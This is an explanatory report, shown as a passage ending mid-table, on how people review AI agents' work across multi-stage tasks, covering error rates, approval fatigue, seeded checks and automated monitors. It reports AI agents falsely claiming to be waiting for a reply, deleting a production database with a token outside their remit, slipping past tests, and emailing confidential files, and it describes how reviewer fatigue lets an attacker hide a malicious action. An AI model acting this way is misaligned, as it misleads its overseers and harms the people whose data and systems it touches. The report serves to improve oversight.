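# Feedback and review schedules for supervising AI agents on multi-stage tasks

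## Agents, stages and the choices in a review schedule

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions with tools, with little or no instruction in between. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can run code, search the web, edit files and send messages. It uses the results to choose its next action, and sometimes continues this way for hours. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, treats the tools as the defining feature. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary software that feeds the model its input, calls the tools, tracks the state of the work and schedules checks.

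Agents are useful because nobody has to direct each action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) notes that this also leaves more room for an agent to misread what its user wants. Wang and colleagues retell one run that went very badly. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. A person who checked halfway through would probably have spotted the problem at once, but nothing in the set-up made the run pause for review.

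Long tasks usually divide naturally into stages. A stage is a part of a task that ends in a deliverable, which is something a person can inspect, such as a cleaned dataset or a draft. In a review, a person inspects the agent's work and may accept, correct or stop it.

Agents produce too much work for people to review all of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents logged six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all their own agents' output. Agents also lose time when they have to wait for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting on human input. Few employers use agents as heavily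 as Anthropic does, but anyone who runs several at once has too little attention to go around. A review schedule rations that attention by setting what people review, how thoroughly, how often, at which points in the task and what triggers a review.

### How errors accumulate over ten stages

Take an agent that prepares a research report in ten stages: plan, source search, screening, data extraction, cleaning, analysis, charts, draft, citation check and final edit. Suppose that each stage has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error, given that everything before it was correct. Call this the error rate per stage. The chance that the whole run contains no serious error is then

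0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

So an agent that gets each of ten stages right 19 times out of 20 still makes an error somewhere in two reports out of five. If the stages differ in difficulty, each gets its own error rate, and the chance of an error-free run is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). The stages don't have to be independent, because each rate is the chance of an error given that all earlier stages were correct. The calculation doesn't cover what happens after the first error. A bad plan may make later errors more likely, and a good citation check may repair an earlier slip, so the 60% chance of an error-free run is not quite the same as the chance of a usable report.

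The result depends heavily on both the rate and the number of stages:

| Error rate per stage | Error-free over 5 stages | Over 10 stages | Over 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Without reviews, the agent would need an error rate of about 1% at every stage, a fifth of its current rate, to produce nine clean reports out of ten.

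Early stages matter more than the even 5% suggests. A run's first error can come at stage eight only if the previous seven stages went well, so with a constant rate, 56% of flawed runs have already gone wrong by the end of stage five. Wang and colleagues found that faults were concentrated much more heavily in the early part of real failed runs. In 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before it showed was another 67% of the run. In the ten-stage report, that roughly corresponds to a mistake in the source search that surfaces around the citation check. These figures need some care because a language model annotated the runs and was told to record the earliest fault that led to the failure. Human labellers, asked a different question about the same runs, often put the decisive mistake later. Still, a long gap between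 a mistake and its symptom leads to more rework, because the agent has to redo everything it built on the mistake in the meantime.

### The five choices

Granularity is the size of the unit a person reviews, which can be an action, a plan, a stage or the finished work. For the research report, a reviewer could look at every search query, the list of sources that passed screening, or only the final text.

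Intensity is how thorough a single review is, measured by the time spent and the evidence examined. One reviewer might skim the table of extracted data for two minutes to see whether the numbers look plausible, while another might open thirty source papers and compare each number with the original. Both would tick "data reviewed" on a checklist, so the checklist would not show how thorough each review was.

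The review interval is the number of actions or stages between one review and the next. An interval of one stage means ten reviews per report, and an interval of five means two, one after cleaning and one after the final edit. Placement is a separate choice of where the reviews fall. A reviewer who can do only two reviews might prefer to read the plan and the analysis. The intervals would then be uneven, and nobody would check the final edit.

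The trigger is whatever starts a review. It can be a timetable (the end of every stage), an event (screening throws out more than half of the sources) or chance (a random draw picks one report in ten). The agent can also trigger a review by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its coding agent, stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions are useful, but an agent that has misread its instructions without noticing has no reason to ask.

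These choices draw on the same reviewer time. An hour is enough for ten six-minute reviews or two thirty-minute ones. Six minutes is plenty of time to review a one-page plan but far too little to check extracted data against the papers.

### Gates, training signals and interruptions

When a reviewer rejects the list of screened sources and sends the agent back, the review acts as a gate. Data extraction doesn't begin until the list is right, and the decision affects only this report. A developer could also record the same verdict and use it to adjust the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The verdict is then a training signal, and it changes how the agent handles later reports. Training signals can be attached to single stages (process feedback) or only to the final result (outcome feedback). Unlike a gate, which has to come before the next stage starts, a training signal can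 arrive a week later.

Most organisations that deploy agents seem to use reviews only as gates. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use or in pilot, 14 of which ran off-the-shelf models with no further training. For such a team, a correction typed into one session helps that session but doesn't carry over to the next report unless somebody edits the agent's standing instructions.

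Gates can be strict or loose. Under the strict form, approval, the agent proposes an action and waits for permission. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) calls such a pause a human-in-the-loop checkpoint, a term that also covers pauses for clarification or other input. Under the loose form, monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person watches and can interrupt.

People tend to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent as they gain experience. Claude Code asks permission for each action by default, but users can switch that off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops). Anthropic interprets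 this as a change in how users supervise rather than a loss of vigilance. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test it before release.

Monitoring fails when the damage is done before anyone can react. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a coding agent that ran into a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task for PocketOS, a car rental platform, in April 2026. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion wiped out the company's production database and its backups, and interrupting the agent a minute later would not have helped. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public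 interface are irreversible. Requiring approval for those alone would take little of a reviewer's time, provided the harness can recognise them. In the research report, they might include emailing a source paper's authors or overwriting the only copy of the raw data.

### Three schedules for one report

Review schedules range from close supervision, where a person approves each action, to scheduled evaluation, where people review finished work at set times. Suppose the agent takes 300 actions to produce the report. The review times below are deliberately modest assumptions.

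| | Close supervision | Reviews at chosen stages | Scheduled evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Single actions | Four deliverables | The finished report |
| Intensity | 30 seconds each | 20 minutes each | 90 minutes |
| Interval | One action | One to four stages | Five reports |
| Placement | Throughout | After plan, data extraction, analysis and final edit | After the final edit |
| Trigger | Each request to act | End of the chosen stage | Every Friday, one of the week's five reports, drawn at random |
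| Reviewer time per report | 150 minutes | 80 minutes | 18 minutes on average |

If every stage review finds every error present and the agent then fixes it, the chance that a review finds a serious error is 5% after the plan, 14% after data extraction, 10% after the analysis and 19% after the final edit. The chance is higher after data extraction than after the plan because three stages have passed without review. A mistake in the source search requires at most three stages of rework.

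Scheduled evaluation does not reduce the share of flawed reports, which stays at 40%. With an audit fraction (the share of deliverables picked for review) of one in five, about 32% of all reports go out with a serious error that nobody has looked for. Scheduled evaluation would therefore be a poor way to protect any particular report, but it lets the organisation estimate how often the agent fails, using about an eighth of the reviewer time that close supervision takes.

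Close supervision has two weaknesses. A reviewer who checks each query may miss a faulty rule for including sources that would be obvious from the screened list. Reviewers also become less attentive as approval requests repeat, an effect called approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more generally in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. A team can also combine schedules, for example by reviewing four stages, requiring approval for outgoing email and auditing a finished report every Friday.

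### Agents and their supervision in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its latest capability estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models have reached tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, an agent is far from dependable on tasks at its 50% horizon, because it fails about as often as it succeeds.

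Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the research report, cleaning and charts resemble work that a computer can check, while planning and screening depend on judgment. A real agent's error rate would therefore probably vary a good deal between stages, and the flat 5% rate is a simplification.

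The most detailed data on how organisations supervise agents are older. Pan and colleagues collected them from April to November 2025, through the 20 interviews and a survey that yielded 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of the systems, the agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it ran fewer than five. 74% relied on people to evaluate the outputs. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of subtasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. Teams that used a second language model as a judge paired it with human review. Some sent experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

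These percentages are imprecise, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating them as fixed estimates of prevalence. Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps and 31 the one about evaluation, so even a random sample would have margins of error of about 12 and 15 points either way. The sample also wasn't random, because they recruited through Berkeley events, meetups and their own professional networks. In their abstract, they report that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, and 52% also ticked model-based judging. It is safer to say that nearly three quarters use human evaluation.

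Newer data measure different things, so they can't simply update the 68%. In Anthropic's figures, which run to early 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls on Anthropic's public interface. This is probably an overestimate, because the model that classified the calls sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, June 2026) reports a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals, which found that use of agents at work had risen sharply over the year and that most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy.

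The most recent survey, reported in Plumb's *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (2026), suggests a move towards more review. It collected answers from 140 people in August 2026. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let agents make some low-risk changes to live systems without human review, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of readers, so the doubling is hard to trust, although the shift away from unreviewed changes also appeared among senior purchasers alone. Respondents had reason to be cautious, since 61% of those whose organisations test agents before release had seen at least one AI agent or feature pass internal tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

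## What a review catches and what it costs

The four stage reviews described above produced clean reports only because each was assumed to find every error. Real reviewers miss errors, and some kinds of review miss most of them. A review's detection probability is the chance that it finds an error that is present. It depends on the intensity of the review, what the reviewer can see, and how many similar requests came before.

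### Detection probability and oversight cost

The research report still gets four 20-minute reviews, after the plan, data extraction, analysis and final edit. Assume that each review covers only the stages since the last one, that the agent fixes whatever the reviewer finds, and that a missed error doesn't change the chance of later errors. If a block of stages between reviews has a chance q of containing a serious error, and the review detects it with probability d, the block remains flawed with probability q(1 − d). The values of q for the four blocks are 5%, 14%, 10% and 19%. The share of reports with no serious errors is the product of the four blocks' chances of having none after review.

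| Detection probability | Reports still flawed | Reviewer time per report | Reviewer time per flawed block found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 90% | 5% | 80 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 40% | 26% | 80 minutes | 7.0 hours |
| 20% | 33% | 80 minutes | 14.0 hours |

With no reviews, 40% of reports are flawed. Reviews take a team 80 minutes whether its reviewers find 90% of errors or only 20%, but at 20% the team gets very little benefit. Its approvals are also less reliable. Before the second review, the extracted data has a 14% chance of containing a serious error. Passing that review lowers the chance to under 2% if reviewers find 90% of errors, but only to about 12% if they find 20%.

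Each review takes up the reviewer's time, interrupts their other work, and keeps the agent waiting, and these add up over all the reviews. Suppose an agent's report goes through four 20-minute reviews. After each one, the reviewer needs another 10 minutes to get back into their own work, and the agent sits idle for two hours before the reviewer opens the file. The four reviews then take two hours of the reviewer's time and delay the report by more than eight hours. Reviewer time and delay are worth recording separately, because a late report may do a lot of harm even if the idle agent costs little.

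Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers set controls before they write a prompt and then work on the plan with the agent before it starts. A team that counts only the time it spends reading finished work will therefore underestimate how much time oversight takes.

More intensive reviews can take less reviewer time per error found. If doubling each review to 40 minutes raised the detection probability from 40% to 90%, the reviewer would spend 6.2 hours per flawed block found instead of 7.0, and only 5% of reports would stay flawed. The experiments so far suggest that extra time alone isn't enough to improve detection that much.

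### Approving single commands

People approve nearly everything a coding agent asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the acceptance rate for permission prompts at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. A high rate doesn't by itself show approval fatigue. If only 3% of requests deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. To measure how often reviewers catch bad requests, someone has to insert requests that are known to be bad.

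Anthropic checked whether 1,053 professional testers would approve a clearly dangerous command. It hired them through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for that study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with the dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

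The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether each proposed action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110.

Having these testers review the commands that the check let through would therefore have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands rather than 6. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

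The human rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but differences between testers could also account for part of the fall, because testers who quickly approve everything reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

The sample is large enough to give the 13.6% a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between people and the automated check. The setting is a bigger concern, because the testers weren't working in their own codebases and had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product change.

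The experiment doesn't measure how well people review a deliverable. Each tester judged one command, probably in a few seconds and while trying to do other work. A reviewer of extracted data has a whole table, the source papers and perhaps 20 minutes, so the 13.6% figure doesn't belong in the calculation above. Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people review larger units more carefully, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests.

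### Reviewing code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied something closer to the review of a deliverable. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to write six short functions each. The researchers arranged for two of the functions to be correct, two to fail the supplied checks, and two to contain a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. They warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

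Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They recognised another four but failed to fix them, so they detected about 45% in total. Their confidence was almost useless as a warning, since in 34 of the 43 failures the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants relied on the supplied checks alone in only six of the failures. In 23, they checked in a generic way, for example by re-running the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one, and in another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. The last four are the defects they recognised but couldn't fix.

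One task shows why generic checks fail. The agent had to work out a member's running balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, and the planted defect left refunds out of the calculation. The supplied example didn't expose this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. Re-running the analysis in the research report is a similarly weak check, because it reproduces the same figures whether or not the agent copied the wrong column from a source paper.

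Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The first figure includes time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so an extra five minutes would not necessarily have led to a fix on the other tasks. Programming skill seemed to help: beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

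The 39% average depends on the choice of defects, so it can't be applied to code review in general. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were also short and the stakes low, and one participant said they would have checked more on serious work.

### How review quality limits reliability

*READY or Not* connects detection to the amount of review an organisation needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states how confident it is. Answers at or above a confidence threshold go out without review, and the rest go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

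R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − c) times the cost of a review.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the audits correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of audits and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. That is 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits for GPT-5.4, despite its slightly higher accuracy alone. Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. The formula implies that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were correct, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's.

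Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the cases, with a safety margin, and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 76%, so the estimated reliabilities were higher, at 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. Comparing systems at a single target is imprecise. Two other systems with identical accuracy needed review rates of 61.9% and 33.9%. The higher rate belonged to the system with the better confidence signal, which had so few usable thresholds that it had to exceed the target by a wide margin.

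The weak point is h, the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. No clinician reviewed these cases, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h would be 90%. If half of the cases sent to review are wrong and the reviewer never spoils a correct one, then h = 0.5 + 0.5d, where d is the probability that the reviewer detects an error. An h of 90% therefore requires a d of 80%. If d were 40%, h would be 70%. Sonnet 5 would still just qualify, because its break-even value is 67.7%, but GPT-5.4 would not, because its break-even value is 80.5%.

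Review quality also limits reliability. With h at 90%, none of the systems could exceed 90% reliability, even if people reviewed every case. An organisation that wants 95% has to improve its reviews or its agent.

### When asking more often catches less

If approval fatigue is strong enough, extra requests can lower the number of dangerous actions that people stop. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple fatigue model of this. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

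r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before fatigue sets in. Up to that point they catch every dangerous action. Each further request lowers the detection probability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 requests and 20% from 65 onwards.

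Turan applied the formula to 125 proposed agent actions, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need a person's approval or a block. A language model gave each action a risk score, and only actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer capacity | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the reviewer sees everything |
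|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a model with no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the assumed fatigue determines the shape of the curve. The actions are also deliberately hard, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they started at about 17%, compared with 100% in the formula.

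The benefit also depends on which requests the system leaves out. With a capacity of 25 and the 125 actions in random order, a reviewer who sees all of them catches about 48% of the dangerous ones. If the system sends only 80 actions, picked at random, the share caught drops to about 41%, because the dangerous actions among the other 45 go through without review. If it instead removes exactly the 42 safe actions, the share rises to about 63%. Cutting requests helps when the discarded ones are mostly harmless, so it requires a way to identify harmless requests.

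An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. Under a policy that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attacker a 40% chance of success. Under a policy that sends 26%, the chance stays at zero until the attacker has used about 100 harmless actions.

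### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the harm to overseers goes beyond tiredness within one session. Agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can follow, and their interfaces show whatever information the system has available instead of what a person needs to make a judgment. Because the agent usually succeeds, overseers seldom have to do the underlying work, and over time they lose both their understanding of what is going on and the skill to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the operator is least prepared when a failure comes.

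When training agents, developers often treat people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well. A tired overseer approves fluent summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so training on those approvals may lead agents to produce more such summaries and plans, which makes careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't report observing it.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) reach a similar conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it is doing and have enough control over it. In the systems they observed, developers tended to provide pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect the knowledge and visibility that users need to decide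 when to use them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a human in the loop does not provide real control if that person gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change.

Part of the problem is the length of an agent's records. Passi and Singh describe a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. But reading only the answer can miss errors. In a laboratory task, an agent that had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies used one fly's speed instead. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the accepted range, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

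Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that keeps changing. They also argue that better explanations won't be enough, since people rarely read explanations closely and may trust a wrong one.

The evidence is stronger for short-term fatigue than for long-term loss of skill. Anthropic's experiment shows a decline over a session, but it didn't follow anyone for months. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, frequent users of agents caught about as many defects as occasional users. This doesn't support the idea that regular use erodes reviewing skill, but a study of 36 people can't rule it out. The two papers share an author, Samir Passi, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Their design criticism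 doesn't depend on the long-term claim, because even a fresh, skilled reviewer would struggle with a 7,230-word log.

### Ways to catch more

The most direct response to approval fatigue is to make fewer requests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. Nobody in these studies randomly varied the number of requests, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that fewer prompts alone would still let about five in six through. The time saved may be the larger gain, since closely supervising one research report takes 150 minutes, enough for four reviews of more than 37 minutes each.

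Better evidence would help reviewers use that time well. An evidence packet is a short collection of the material a reviewer needs to judge a deliverable, with links to the original records. For the extracted data, it could show each number beside the passage it came from, list the papers the agent excluded, and flag any choice the plan didn't cover. The packet should draw on files and action logs, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong or conceal a failure. Mitchell and colleagues point out that even the reasoning an agent displays as it works may not reflect what drove its actions.

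Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested a method for assembling this kind of evidence. Ordinary software, without a language model, groups fragments of code or action logs into behaviours and links each behaviour to its source. One of their experiments used code in which someone had changed a documented behaviour without making the existing tests fail, for example by accepting answers with a similar meaning where the specification required an exact match. Eight AI models acted as monitors, and in most settings the method made them better at detecting such changes and locating the evidence. Sun and colleagues measured the effect only for AI monitors and offer just five illustrative cases for human reviewers.

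There are indirect reasons to expect people to benefit too. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Useful evidence is therefore often available to whoever assembles the packet. In the coding study, participants who produced evidence of a defect recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. They had already worked out what to test, so a reviewer who only receives the same evidence might do worse.

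A packet can also be very small. Passi and Singh observed one biologist who checks an agent's analysis of fly movement by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. A glance at the plot reveals many mistakes, but the plot still looks right if the agent shifts every label by one video frame.

A team has to measure its detection probability to find out whether any of this works. Ordinary reviews don't allow that because nobody knows which errors they missed. A seeded check makes the measurement possible by planting a known error in the work. Anthropic's dangerous prompt and the silent defects in the coding study were both seeded checks. In the research report, someone could change a figure in the extracted table, record the change, and restore the original after the review, whether or not the reviewer noticed.

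Suppose that reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors and also 7 real ones. They caught an estimated 14/20 = 70% of errors, so the work probably contained about 7/0.7 = 10 real errors, of which about three remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The estimate also fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Detection rates in the coding study ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, which shows how much the choice of error matters.

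Seeded checks may also improve the reviewers. Between the two rounds of the coding study, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the rise. The added alertness may not last. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so they are weak evidence that reminders need repeating.

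Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes, such as performance evaluation. Once the scores count towards appraisals, reviewers have a reason to hunt for planted errors and neglect real ones.

Automated first checks have the strongest evidence behind them, at least for single actions. Anthropic's check uses a fast filter to flag suspicious actions, then a slower step that reasons about only those. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, the 300 actions behind a research report would produce about one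 false alarm.

The check did worse on real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions, missing 17% of 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved.

Data from real use also support the experiment's findings, though less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Among business customers, users of auto mode also submitted about 25% more code changes for review, which gives some idea of how much interruptions and waiting slow work down. Users chose their own mode in both comparisons, so differences between the users may explain part of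 the gaps.

In the research report, software could confirm that every citation exists, the totals add up and each extracted number appears in its source. It would be less useful for judging whether the agent screened out the right papers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But if they approve those changes as quickly as the testers approved commands, their review will add very little to the automated one.

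## What to review: single actions, plans, stages or the finished work

People catch few bad commands when they approve them one at a time, so they may do better to review a plan, a stage's deliverable or the finished work instead. But whichever of these four they review, they will miss some errors that they would have seen by reviewing another.

### What each unit shows and hides

An action is one use of a tool, such as a search query, a file edit or an email. Someone who reviews actions sees what the agent is about to do, so they can stop it from deleting the wrong folder or writing to the wrong person. It is much harder for them to tell whether the action serves the user's purpose. They also can't see omissions, because a search the agent never runs produces no request to approve.

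People who review single actions also depend on an accurate description of each action. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it carried out. In a travel booking, for example, the agent listed a click on 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

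A plan is the list of steps the agent intends to take. Reading it before the work starts can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the request, left out a step or chosen an unsuitable source. This review can't catch mistakes the agent makes later, and the plan goes out of date if the agent changes course.

A reviewer can compare the deliverable of a stage, such as a table of extracted data, with the plan and the source papers. But a table that looks right doesn't show how the agent filled it in or what else the agent did along the way.

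Only the finished work shows whether all the parts fit together and answer the question. But intermediate mistakes are hard to spot in it, because clear text and tidy charts look the same whether or not the numbers behind them are right. Some people check only whether the result seems to work. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their coding experiment. One said they paid little attention to what an agent was doing unless it wasn't working, and another began checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

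A reviewer who finds a fault in finished work still has to find the step that caused it. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues usually skimmed the agent's whole history, then went through it from the beginning until they found the first bad step. They then told the agent how to fix the mistake and waited while it redid the rest. In five of the 40 trials, they failed to identify an error. Two were hotel bookings where it was unclear whether the agent's choice counted as wrong. The other three were runs of a cooking game in which participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find where the error began.

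### Three errors in the research report

Suppose a client asks whether a four-day working week reduces staff turnover. The table shows whether reviewing single actions, plans, stages or the finished work would catch each of three errors in the agent's report.

| Unit reviewed | The report is about productivity, not turnover | One turnover figure comes from the wrong column | The agent emails a confidential file to an outsider |
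|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | Unlikely, since every query and calculation is correct | Only if the reviewer opens the source paper | Yes, if approval comes before sending |
| Plan | Yes, if the plan names the outcome to measure | No | Only if the plan mentions contacting people |
| Stage deliverable | Probably, at source search or screening | Yes, at data extraction | Unlikely |
| Finished report | Yes, but after ten stages of work | Unlikely | Unlikely |

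If an agent sets out to answer the wrong question, the mistake takes the least work to fix when the plan is reviewed, because the agent has completed only one stage. A reviewer who misses it then and compares later deliverables only with the plan will keep approving work that follows the plan but answers the wrong question. Reviewers therefore need the client's original request in front of them at every review.

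The wrong figure enters at stage four, data extraction. The plan correctly tells the agent to extract turnover figures, and the analysis, charts and text all agree because they use the same wrong number. A reviewer of the finished report could find the error by tracing every figure back to its paper, but this would mean checking the extraction six stages late, and the agent might then have to redo seven stages instead of one.

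During data extraction, the agent finds that a paper lacks a number it needs, so it emails the paper's author and attaches the client's confidential brief. The author replies with the number, which makes the table more complete and more likely to pass review. Only approval before sending would have prevented the disclosure. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that such a checkpoint needs an independent basis for judgment and the power to stop the action. Here, the reviewer would need to see the attachment as well as the address.

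### How errors travel through a long task

The right unit to review also depends on what happens to an error after it occurs. Wang and colleagues looked for several patterns in their 95 failed runs, and a run could show more than one.

| Pattern | Example in the research report | Failed runs | Unit most likely to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure: an error gets many chances to occur | The agent makes 200 separate screening decisions | 38 | Stage |
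| Contamination: the agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it | The wrong turnover figure passes from the table into the analysis | 74 | Stage, before the reuse |
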